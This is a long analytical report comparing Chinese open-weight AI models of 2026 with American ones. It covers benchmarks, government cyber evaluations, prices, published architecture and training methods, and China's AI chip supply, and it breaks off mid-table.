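Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights), was the largest open-weight model when the company announced it in July 2026. In Moonshot's own results on 35 benchmarks, K3 lost to the best American model, Claude Fable 5, on most tests. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Fable 5 on 12, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Opus 4.8 on 30.

Of these 35 benchmarks, 12 cover vision, 12 cover agent work, eight cover coding and three cover knowledge and reasoning. None covers hacking, biology, chemistry or long documents, and scaling01 found no serious test of mathematics. A count of wins measures breadth only if the tests are spread evenly across what people want a model to do. scaling01 accepts that K3 is comparable with the best American models at coding, but not that it is better overall than Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

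Outside tests confirmed two of K3's strengths. It ranked first on WebDev Arena, where models build web pages, ahead of Fable 5. It also matched Fable 5 on KernelBench, which tests how well models write GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on its chips. Efficient kernels make an AI developer's experiments faster and cheaper. K3 was much weaker on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, where it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old.

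The two governments' institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested one of the missing domains, cyber capabilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 made partial progress on many of the benchmark's 41 flaws but never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading American models achieved it on an average of 20.

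The institutes also ran a simulated attack on a company network, the 32-step exercise that AISI had used for its estimate of the open-weight lag. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models between steps 28 and 29. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models had finished it in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, and the exercise did not penalize models for setting off alarms.

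K3 appears closer to slightly older American models. In CAISI's assessment two weeks earlier, GPT-5.5 scored 41% on ExploitBench and Opus 4.8 scored 38%, putting K3 six to nine points behind. This comparison is rough because GLM-5.2's score differs by three points between the two assessments. The institutes also had limited access to K3 before Moonshot published its weights, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

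Both governments switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full capabilities. Ordinary customers can't do that, whereas K3 developed attacks even with its safeguards on. For someone without special access, the difference in hacking help is therefore smaller than you would expect from the scores.

### The autumn releases

The best independent evidence on the later models comes from Artificial Analysis, which rebuilt its index on 27 October. The new version gives 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or held-out answers (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, released four days before the rebuild, ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the old index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). On the new index it scored 46, behind Astra at 57 and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, at 58.

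The revision widened the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader from three points to 12, although the models themselves had not changed. By late November the gap had grown by 15 points in total. The new tests account for nine of those points, and later changes in the models' scores, mainly due to the arrival of Claude Fable 5.2, account for the other six.

Moonshot had made a narrower claim for K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with much more post-training. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for Astra. The test makes up a tenth of Artificial Analysis's index, so a model could match the leaders on it and still trail well behind overall.

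Several of Moonshot's other claims come from its own unpublished tests. IT之家's *Kimi K3.1 Pro 正式发布*, a Chinese news report on the launch, lists three in-house finance benchmarks and one for factual errors, on which the share of false statements fell from 23.4% for K3 to 8.3% for K3.1 Pro. Moonshot built the factual-error test from cases where models are prone to error, so neither figure is a normal error rate. These results compare K3.1 Pro with K3, not with American models. Moonshot put the weights online in early November, so outsiders can run their own tests.

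DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September and an improved version, V4.1 Flash-1017, on 17 October. The Turkish technology site Tamindir reports the company's test results in *DeepSeek'in Yeni Modeli Bazı Testlerde Claude'u Geride Bıraktı* (2026). In those results, the new version beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 10 of 11 tests but lost to Claude Opus 5 on six. It led Opus 5 by 77 to 74 on the coding test DeepSWE and trailed it by 42.6 to 56.3 on Humanity's Last Exam.

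DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 scored 45 to Opus 5.5's 58 on the old Artificial Analysis index, according to Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever*. On the new index, Opus 5.5 still scores 58 but the DeepSeek model scores 32, doubling the gap from 13 points to 26. The DeepSeek model also often gives wrong answers instead of declining to answer. It got 43% of the questions right on Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, a good result for an open-weight model, but ranked near the bottom at avoiding made-up answers.

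The new index also includes a private test on which Chinese models did well. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks from real open-source projects and assesses whether each project's maintainers would accept the model's change. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports scores of 28% for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017, 25.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 25.5% for K3.1 Pro. But Gemini 4 Argon leads V4.1 Flash-1017 by 18 points on the full index.

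A larger DeepSeek model, V4.1 Pro, seems to have been in limited testing by early November. 凤凰网's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026), a post on a Chinese news portal, describes a developer's private test of 50 tasks. The version DeepSeek was then serving passed 32, compared with 24 for the August version of V4 Pro. Part of that gain could be luck, since there were so few tasks. The developer also inferred from the model's behaviour that DeepSeek had replaced the earlier version.

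There is less independent evidence on the other three autumn models. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 32 on the new index, level with V4.1 Flash-1017, although Epoch AI ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models in cyber. K3.1 Pro overtook Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro on the old index. MiMo can't have scored higher than 32 on the new one, because Artificial Analysis names GLM-5.3 and V4.1 Flash-1017 as the leading open-weight models there.

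Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports the company's claim that the model scored near the top of coding benchmarks, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and K3.1 Pro. Later that month, Tom's Hardware still named K3.1 Pro as the leading Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index and wrote that users seemed to like Qwen 4 less. Alibaba kept the weights closed, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). This makes Qwen4-Max harder to check than GLM-5.2, which CAISI ran on its own servers. Qwen4-Max's testers have to send their questions to machines that Alibaba controls, so a private test loses some of its value.

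### Tuning to tests or narrower ability

Chinese models tend to do better on the tests their makers report than on those that outsiders add. One possible reason is that the makers tune their models to public tests, and another is that the models' abilities are real but narrow. We can check for tuning by comparing scores on public and private tests within one domain, and for narrowness by comparing scores on public tests across several domains.

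Software engineering offers the most direct check on tuning to public benchmarks. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was seven points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 34 points behind on the private PortBench, a pattern that tuning would produce. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, has almost the same two scores as V4 Pro, and Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by six points on the public test and lost by 17 on the private one. Either American developers also tune to SWE-Bench, or PortBench is a harder test of somewhat different skills. Concluding from these scores that DeepSeek tuned its model would mean concluding the same about American developers.

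The revised Artificial Analysis index has a similar problem. Chinese models fell when the share of private tests rose, but Artificial Analysis also made some tests harder, added a set of scientific research tasks and dropped a test of reasoning over long documents. Tuning probably explains some of the fall. To find out how much, a tester would need private questions of the same kind and difficulty as the public ones.

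There is better evidence that the abilities are narrower. Chinese models do badly on ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, even though both are public and a company that only wanted high scores could have trained on them too. DeepSeek's own table shows V4.1 Flash-1017 ahead of Opus 5 on coding and far behind on hard academic questions, although companies can tune models for both tests. The DeepSeek model's good result on FrontierCode also supports this, since that test's questions are private.

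The pattern also predates the 2026 models. In tests by CAISI (2025), Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 by 93% to 92% on one school mathematics test, but scored 40% to GPT-5's 74% on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges.

Both explanations are probably true, but narrower ability accounts for more of what testers have found. Distillation might contribute to that narrowness, as The Decoder suggests for K3's weakness in hacking. A simpler possibility is that companies with limited resources train hardest for the work customers pay for, which is now mostly coding and agent tasks.

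The developers have a reasonable defence. They reported real scores, including on tests that they lost. Everyone who publishes benchmarks has to choose some, and a company selling a coding assistant has little reason to lead with hacking. Results also depend on settings, as Z.ai's mathematics prompt shows. Equal limits on computing effort, like CAISI's, are a fair way to measure ability, but a customer with a fixed budget could let a cheap model work for much longer. Most importantly, by publishing their weights, most of these companies have let critics test their models in a way that OpenAI and Anthropic do not allow for their best models. But this defence does not cover Z.ai's comparison with Opus 4.8, which failed even in the area that Z.ai chose.

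### Price

Chinese developers have a stronger claim to low prices than to matching the frontier. In September 2025 CAISI found that an American model did the same work as DeepSeek's V3.1 for 35% less on average. By the spring of 2026 the American cost advantage had largely gone. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that came close on both ability and price per token. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI's parent department had used the 2025 evaluation to announce that "American AI dominates", which makes a result in DeepSeek's favour from the same agency somewhat more credible.

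The range is wide partly because the two companies charge differently. These are prices in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | New input | Repeated input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.74 | 0.0145 | 3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.75 | 0.075 | 4.50 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, off-peak | 0.15 | 0.003 | 0.60 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, converted from yuan | about 2 | about 0.20 | about 10 |

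V4 Pro costs more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for new text, but only a fifth as much for text it has already processed. The lower price helps an agent that keeps rereading the same files, but not a user who asks one question about a long document. The bill also depends on how many tokens a model needs for a task, so CAISI compared the cost of whole tasks, counting only those that both models solved. This is fairer than comparing price lists, but it leaves out the cost of each model's failed attempts.

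V4.1 Flash-1017 is cheaper still. Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance* lists output prices per million tokens of $20 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $25 for Claude Opus 5, which is about 40 times DeepSeek's off-peak price. Tamindir reports that, on DeepSeek's own chart, a DeepSWE task costs about $0.20 with the new model and $6 to $12 with Opus 5. These figures come from the seller, but Artificial Analysis' rankings, as reported by Tom's Hardware, also place the model among the cheapest large open-weight models per task, behind only MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

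The discount is smaller for the best Chinese model. Moonshot charges about $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro in China, which is about 17 times what DeepSeek charges off-peak for V4.1 Flash-1017 and two-fifths of the price of Opus 5. Prices also don't show what the models cost the companies, which may be selling at a loss or with help from the state. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that Chinese state policy and capital are behind the spread of open-weight models. Although the committee wants Washington to support American alternatives, it concludes that American companies adopt Chinese models because they are cheap, perform near the frontier and are easy to customise, and that no American open-weight model competes at that price and quality.

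Low prices help most with tasks that a model can already do reliably. K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts. At that rate, a user would need ten attempts on average for one success, compared with about one and a half with the most reliable American models. K3 would therefore be cheaper only if each attempt cost less than about a sixth as much.

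## Finding what Chinese developers invented themselves

A Chinese developer can charge less than its rivals because it accepts a loss, copied expensive work, or found a cheaper way to build and run models. At an April 2026 House committee hearing on Chinese theft of American AI, Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said that the third explanation is partly true. He called the copying serious, but said that it doesn't fully explain China's progress and that Chinese laboratories are making "genuine innovations" that American researchers recognise.

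To check a claim that a Chinese developer invented a method, we can look for a published description detailed enough for others to rebuild it, outsiders who have rebuilt it, and American developers who use it. Use by American developers is the strongest evidence, since they have little reason to adopt a method if they already have a better one. But it can't prove who was first, because OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about how they build their models and may have used the same idea earlier. Nearly every method also improves on an older one, so we have to ask what the Chinese developer added.

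### A smaller memory and fewer active parameters

A language model writes one token at a time. To choose the next token, its attention layers look back at all the earlier ones. For each earlier token, the model stores a key, which it uses to judge whether the token is relevant, and a value, which holds the information it retrieves. These keys and values make up the KV cache, which grows with the text. For long texts, the cache fills much of a chip's memory, which limits how many users the chip can serve at once.

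DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) with its V2 model in May 2024. An attention layer has many "heads" that look for different things, and in a standard design each head stores its own keys and values. MLA works differently:

1. The layer compresses each token into one short list of numbers, shared by all heads, and stores only that list.
2. Each head has learned its own way of expanding the list into a key and a value.
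3. When the model runs, it merges this expansion into neighbouring calculations, so it never has to write out the full keys and values.

V3 has 128 heads per layer, each with keys and values of 128 numbers. A standard design would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer, while MLA stores 576. DeepSeek reported that V2's cache was 93.3% smaller than that of its previous large model, but part of that reduction came from using fewer layers and storing each number less precisely.

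V2 and V3 also use a mixture of experts, a design that Google researchers developed years earlier. Each model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so it needs about an eighteenth of the computation it would need if it used them all.

DeepSeek made two changes to this design. It divided the experts into smaller, more specialised ones and added a shared expert that handles every token. It also found a new way to balance the work between experts. Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts, so the chips holding the other experts sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but this can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead gives each expert an adjustable bonus in the router's ranking, lowering it when the expert is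 overloaded and raising it when the expert is underused. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's latest technical report, V4 Pro still uses this method, along with a very small imbalance penalty, and uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token.

DeepSeek said that V2 cost 42.5% less to train than its predecessor and could generate up to 5.76 times as much text in the same time. But the predecessor used all of its 67 billion parameters for every token, so an ordinary mixture of experts would also have produced some of these gains.

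### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek calculated V3's famous training cost by multiplying its chip-hours by $2, an assumed hourly rent for the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip made for the Chinese market:

| Stage of training | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
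| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

At $3 an hour, the same run would have cost $8.4 million. The calculation leaves out several other costs:

- Earlier research and experiments.
- Salaries.
- The purchase of the hardware. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, which would cost about $61 million at an assumed $30,000 each.
- R1's own training, which DeepSeek later put at about $294,000, also at $2 an hour.

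Including R1 would raise the total to only about $5.9 million, but the other omitted costs are much larger. The $5.6 million is a plausible cost for the final run, and it should be compared with the cost of final runs for American models, not with the budgets of American companies.

Even that comparison doesn't put DeepSeek far ahead. In his January 2025 essay, Amodei argued that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 to be weaker than the best American models of the previous year, a difference he valued at roughly a factor of two in cost. By his reckoning, V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as those models. Eight times $5.6 million is about $45 million, which fits the tens of millions that American companies were spending. Amodei competes with DeepSeek, and the fourfold figure is his own estimate. But he also conceded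 that the first company to demonstrate the expected saving was, for the first time, Chinese.

### Learning from a group of answers

DeepSeek described group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning and then used it to train R1. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. Training has to compare each reward with an expected reward, because a correct answer to an easy question teaches the model little. PPO, which OpenAI published in 2017, trains a second model, the critic, to predict the reward. The critic is often as large as the model it helps to train.

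GRPO replaces the critic with the average reward of a group of answers:

1. The model writes G answers to the same question. In the 2024 paper, G was 64.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward r, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program calculates how much better or worse each answer is than the rest of its group. This is the answer's advantage, A:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

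4. The program makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely. A limit taken from PPO stops any single update from changing the model too much.

Suppose the model writes four answers and one is correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

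GRPO saves the memory and computation needed to train a critic. How much this reduces the computation for a whole run varies, because GRPO needs many answers per question and generating long answers also takes a lot of computation.

Other companies have adopted both the method and the recipe. Nvidia used GRPO in 2025 to train the largest of its Llama-Nemotron models. Beren, a blogger who works at the American AI company Zyphra, points out that DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it examples of reasoning, and that Microsoft recently set out to do the same. Beren doubts that Microsoft removed every reasoning example from its training data, because the internet is now full of them.

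DeepSeek still uses GRPO in V4 to train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work. It then trains a single model to match the specialists' predictions on text that the single model generates. This step is a form of distillation, but from DeepSeek's own models. DeepSeek credits the technique to outside researchers, including the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab.

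### Sparse attention for long texts

MLA reduces what a model stores for each token, but every new token still has to be compared with all the earlier ones. Processing a text twice as long therefore takes about four times as much attention computation. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, introduced with V3.2 in 2025, adds a small, cheap scoring network called an indexer. The indexer estimates which parts of the earlier text matter for the current token, and the main attention layer reads only those. In V4, the score of an earlier block s for the current token t is:

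I(t, s) = Σₕ w(t, h) · ReLU(q(t, h) · K(s))

Here q(t, h) is a short list of numbers describing the content that the indexer's head h is meant to match, and K(s) is a short summary of the block. Their product is large when they match. ReLU turns negative values into zero, and w(t, h) sets how much each head counts. The model keeps only the blocks with the highest scores.

V4 combines this selection with compression, in two kinds of layer that alternate. For a text of a million tokens, V4 Pro works as follows:

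- In one kind of layer, the model merges every four tokens into one entry, which leaves 250,000 entries. The indexer picks 1,024 of them.
- In the other kind, it merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all of the roughly 7,800 that result.
- Both kinds also read the last 128 tokens without compression, since recent words usually matter most.

DeepSeek estimates that V4 Pro, at this length, needs 27% of V3.2's computation for each new token and 10% of its cache, even though it uses more parameters per token. The smaller V4 Flash needs 10% of the computation and 7% of the cache, partly because it uses fewer parameters. Short texts benefit much less because attention accounts for less of their computation.

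Outsiders have confirmed how the method works, but not how much it saves. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes experiments using the published weights of V4 Flash. It describes 21 layers that select 512 entries each and 20 that use the heavier compression, which matches DeepSeek's report. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* and NVIDIA repeat DeepSeek's efficiency figures without presenting them as their own measurements.

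Other Chinese developers quickly adopted sparse attention. Chan names Z.ai as one of them. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that Moonshot used it in 24 layers of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash combines sparse attention with a second DeepSeek technique and an attention method that Moonshot developed. Chinese companies therefore benefit from each other's publications as well as from American ones.

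### Moonshot's fixed-size memory

Moonshot's method, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), does away with the growing cache in most layers. codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, explains that each attention head has a single matrix of 128 by 128 numbers instead, which stays the same size however long the text is. For each new token, with key k and value v, the head updates its matrix S:

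S_new = (I − βkkᵀ) Diag(α) S_old + βkvᵀ

The head first fades each row of the old matrix by that row's factor in α. It then erases some of what the matrix held under the key k and writes the new value v under that key. The number β controls how strongly it erases and writes, and I is the identity matrix, which on its own would leave the contents unchanged.

Moonshot started from Gated DeltaNet, a method from researchers at MIT and Nvidia that fades the whole matrix by one factor. *Kimi Linear*, the technical report that introduced KDA, presents finer control over forgetting as the main addition. Researchers funded by the European Commission and others have since analysed and extended the method in *Complex KDA* (2026).

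The matrix holds 16,384 numbers. A standard head that stores 256 numbers per token exceeds that after 64 tokens. But a matrix of fixed size can't preserve every detail of a long text, so K3 uses KDA in 69 of its 93 layers and MLA in the other 24. The part of the cache that grows with the text is therefore about 74% smaller than it would be with MLA in every layer.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* claims a larger overall gain, with K3 reaching about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of K2. Moonshot's release announcement, in 华尔街见闻's *Kimi K3开放日*, defines this as 2.5 times as much intelligence per unit of compute. Moonshot credits better data and training recipes as well as the new architecture, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from KDA. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports the figure as the company's claim.

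Some of K3's other parts save nothing or are not clearly Moonshot's own. Raschka notes that one change, which lets layers directly use the outputs of much earlier layers, improves K3 slightly but adds about 4% to the cost of training. He also finds that K3's mixture-of-experts design is essentially the same as Nemotron 3 Ultra's, from Nvidia. Moonshot did not pass its savings on as a low price either. K3 launched at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) contrasts this with R1, which sold at a discount.

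### Running on Huawei chips and training on them

If Chinese developers can do without Nvidia, American export controls become much less effective. Claims that a model "runs on Huawei" often confuse training a model with serving it, which means running the finished model for users. A modest number of chips can serve a model, but pre-training a frontier model takes thousands, which have to exchange results for weeks without the run failing.

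The evidence on V4 is mostly about serving. DeepSeek wrote a program that moves data between chips while they are still calculating, and tested it on both Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend chips. It reports speedups of 1.5 to 1.73 times for ordinary serving. The public version of the program is written for Nvidia's software. SemiAnalysis says Huawei demonstrated V4 running on Ascend chips from the day the model was released.

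DeepSeek's report lists the amount of text, batch sizes and learning rates used in pre-training, but not the chips. DeepSeek's Huawei test therefore isn't evidence that it pre-trained V4 on Ascend. Serving does overlap with post-training, because the model has to write huge numbers of answers during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek measured speedups of up to 1.96 times for this kind of work. A company could therefore use Huawei chips to generate the answers and Nvidia chips to update the weights, though DeepSeek doesn't say that it did.

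The available evidence suggests that Moonshot uses Nvidia chips. Its release announcement gives the speed of its KDA software on the H20, an Nvidia chip designed for China. White House officials have accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted Nvidia hardware, and the company had not publicly responded when Digital Trends published *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*.

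### American use of Chinese models

American companies also use finished Chinese models. Chan cites a growing number of Silicon Valley start-ups and Airbnb, whose chief executive said its customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Dell lists one of its Nvidia-based servers as compatible on its page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. SemiAnalysis reports that V4 ran poorly on AMD's software at first, and that AMD engineers spent the following month improving that software. SemiAnalysis's own staff fixed part of Nvidia's software.

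The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* reports that American businesses account for 30 to 46% of enterprise use of Chinese open-weight models through gateways such as OpenRouter, which give customers access to many models. The newspaper doesn't name the underlying data. Chinese models could still account for a much smaller share of American businesses' AI use.

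None of this is good evidence of invention. Airbnb's chief executive praised Qwen for being fast, capable and inexpensive, but a copied model could be all of these. Nvidia's use of GRPO is better evidence of originality, since Nvidia could have used PPO or developed its own method.

### Do published methods narrow the gap?

A sceptic can accept that these inventions are real but doubt that they help China catch up, because American developers can copy them. Suppose American developers have five times as much compute as Chinese ones, and a Chinese company finds a way to get twice as much out of each chip. The American advantage falls to 2.5 times, but returns to five times once American developers adopt the method. They may do so quickly, because DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their methods and much of their code.

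American developers might even gain more. A newsletter post by Epoch AI describes experiments in which replacing an older design with the Transformer, which underlies today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at a small scale and 26 at a scale thirty times larger. If some Chinese methods also work better at larger scales, the developers with the most compute will benefit most from them.

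The sceptic may add that American laboratories produce more of these gains in the first place. This is plausible, since they have more chips for experiments and were first with reasoning models, but hard to show because the leading ones keep their methods secret. The Epoch AI post doesn't compare countries. It gives a rough guess that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold a year worldwide, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold, and suggests that much of this may come from better data. Moonshot's claimed gain of 2.5 times, over the year between K2 and K3, is near the bottom of that range. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the comparison gives no sign that Moonshot is improving faster than the field.

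Developers in the United States and China also adopt each other's methods. In 2024, the US-based researcher Keller Jordan and his colleagues published Muon, a rule for updating a model's weights during training. Moonshot adapted it for large models, and DeepSeek built on Moonshot's version for V4. DeepSeek also credits OpenAI as a source for two techniques in V4, one of which helped keep training stable. A developer in either country would fall behind if it ignored the other country's publications.

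The sceptic's argument is weakest for methods that make up for restricted hardware. To meet American export rules, Nvidia gave the H800 slower links to other chips than the H100 has. DeepSeek hides much of the resulting delay by moving data while the chips calculate. The company calculates that, for V4 Pro, each gigabyte per second of link speed is enough to keep up with 6.1 trillion calculations per second, and that faster links would add little. American developers can copy this technique, but they gain less from it because their chips already have fast links. The technique reduces the damage that export controls do to Chinese developers for as long as the controls last.

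## Counting the chips Chinese developers can use

The fewer chips Chinese developers can get, the more they need methods that save compute. Published comparisons range from seven to more than a hundred times as much compute in America as in China, largely because they count different things. Chinese companies make some AI chips, but Chinese data centres hold many more because companies also import them, legally or not. Chinese developers also rent time on chips in other countries, such as Malaysia, Singapore and Norway.

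Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e). They divide a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by those of Nvidia's H100, a method that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* takes from Epoch AI. A chip half as fast counts as 0.5. The measure leaves out memory, the links between chips and software quality.

| What it counts | Best estimate | Range |
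|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 H100e | under 4% of Nvidia's output, 6% at most |
| Chips in China at the end of 2025 | about 2 million H100e | about 1.5 to 2.8 million |
| Chips that Chinese companies could use anywhere, around the end of 2025 | no useful central estimate | about 2 to 12 million |

The production figure comes from Epoch AI and covers one year, while the other two count chips accumulated over several years. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that China had about 1.2 million H100 equivalents from legal imports and domestic production, plus a median estimate of 660,000 from smuggling. The total is only slightly more than the 1.7 million that OpenAI alone had at the time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

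ChinaTalk's estimate is higher, at about 2.8 million. One of its analysts counted the supply of chips, and another estimated the number from demand without seeing the first result. The two figures nearly matched, but this may be luck, because a demand estimate should include rented chips that a supply count misses. The second analyst acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

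Rented chips are the largest unknown. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives the only public estimate, 670,000 to 9 million H100 equivalents. The higher figure is an upper limit, based on what American cloud companies have left after serving American labs.

### Three ratios and where they come from

80,000 Hours says the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. We can reconstruct this figure from chip ownership. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, American cloud companies hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) sold since 2022, or 80%, and Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025. Dividing 80 by 5 gives 16.

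But that 5% excludes smuggled chips. With 2 million H100e in China, the ratio of American to Chinese compute falls to about eight. If Chinese companies also rent 670,000 H100e from American clouds, the lowest estimate, counting those chips as Chinese instead of American lowers the ratio to about six. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* tracks chips through customs records and finds that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a similar ratio of about seven.

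Two other estimates are close to ten. In 2025 Heim, who then led research on compute at the think tank RAND, put the American advantage at roughly tenfold in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a study that gives 11 times, but only if Washington tightens China's access to American compute. For the chips that Chinese companies can use, six to eight times is a better estimate of the American advantage than 16, and heavy renting could lower it further.

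80,000 Hours also says that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. This matches an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, quotes that estimate as 6.89 million B300-class chips for the United States in 2026 against 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei, or 43 to 111 times as many. Epoch AI's figures give a ratio of about 26, because Epoch compares Huawei with Nvidia alone and expects Huawei to produce more. TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so the United States "makes" them only in a loose sense. The ratio also describes new production, so it is a poor guide to what Chinese developers have today.

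The last of the three figures is a forecast that about two thirds of Chinese AI computing power will come from American chips by the end of 2027. 80,000 Hours counts legal purchases, smuggling and renting as the sources. For the share to settle at two thirds, Chinese companies need about two units of American compute for every one that Huawei makes. In 2026 they would need about 1.8 million H100e of American chips alongside Huawei's output, nearly four times what Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in during 2025. The forecast therefore depends on renting or on large legal sales, and it predates the November 2026 American rule against renting.

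### What holds Huawei back

Chip factories print circuits with light. The finest printing requires extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that Huawei relies on, uses older machines and prints the same layer several times to get finer detail. This costs more and spoils more chips. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chip.

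Memory is an even tighter limit for now. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed right beside the processor, to supply it with data fast enough. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the United States banned their sale to China in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's production for the year depends on where the memory comes from:

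| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16% of these chips use Chinese HBM. 80,000 Hours gives the same percentage for chips with Chinese-made memory of any kind. That is probably too low, because the 950PR's slower memory could also come from CXMT, China's largest memory maker. If it does, about two thirds of Huawei's chips have Chinese memory, but half of all its chips have the slower kind, which limits what they can do.

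The processors are not all Chinese either. Heim reports that Huawei breached the export rules by using a proxy company to get about 3 million processor dies from TSMC, or about 1 million H100e. A teardown of the 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found TSMC dies and South Korean memory. Huawei can therefore make less with Chinese parts alone than its past production suggests.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100e in 2028 if it had only Chinese HBM, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Adding ten times as much smuggled memory would raise that share to only 11%. Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Epoch AI estimates 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, less than a fifth of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Other Chinese companies, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, also design AI chips, so China's total output is higher than Huawei's, but they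 compete with Huawei for the same scarce memory.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar result even though it assumes that Huawei makes many more chips, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Huawei still goes from producing 4% as much computing power as Nvidia to 2%, because Nvidia's chips improve faster.

### One Huawei chip against one Nvidia chip

Huawei's Ascend 950DT was due in the last quarter of 2026, and Nvidia's Rubin in the second half of the year. Their advertised specifications, as Tom's Hardware and Epoch AI report them, are as follows:

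| | Ascend 950DT | Rubin | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations per second | 2 quadrillion | 35 quadrillion | 17.5 times |
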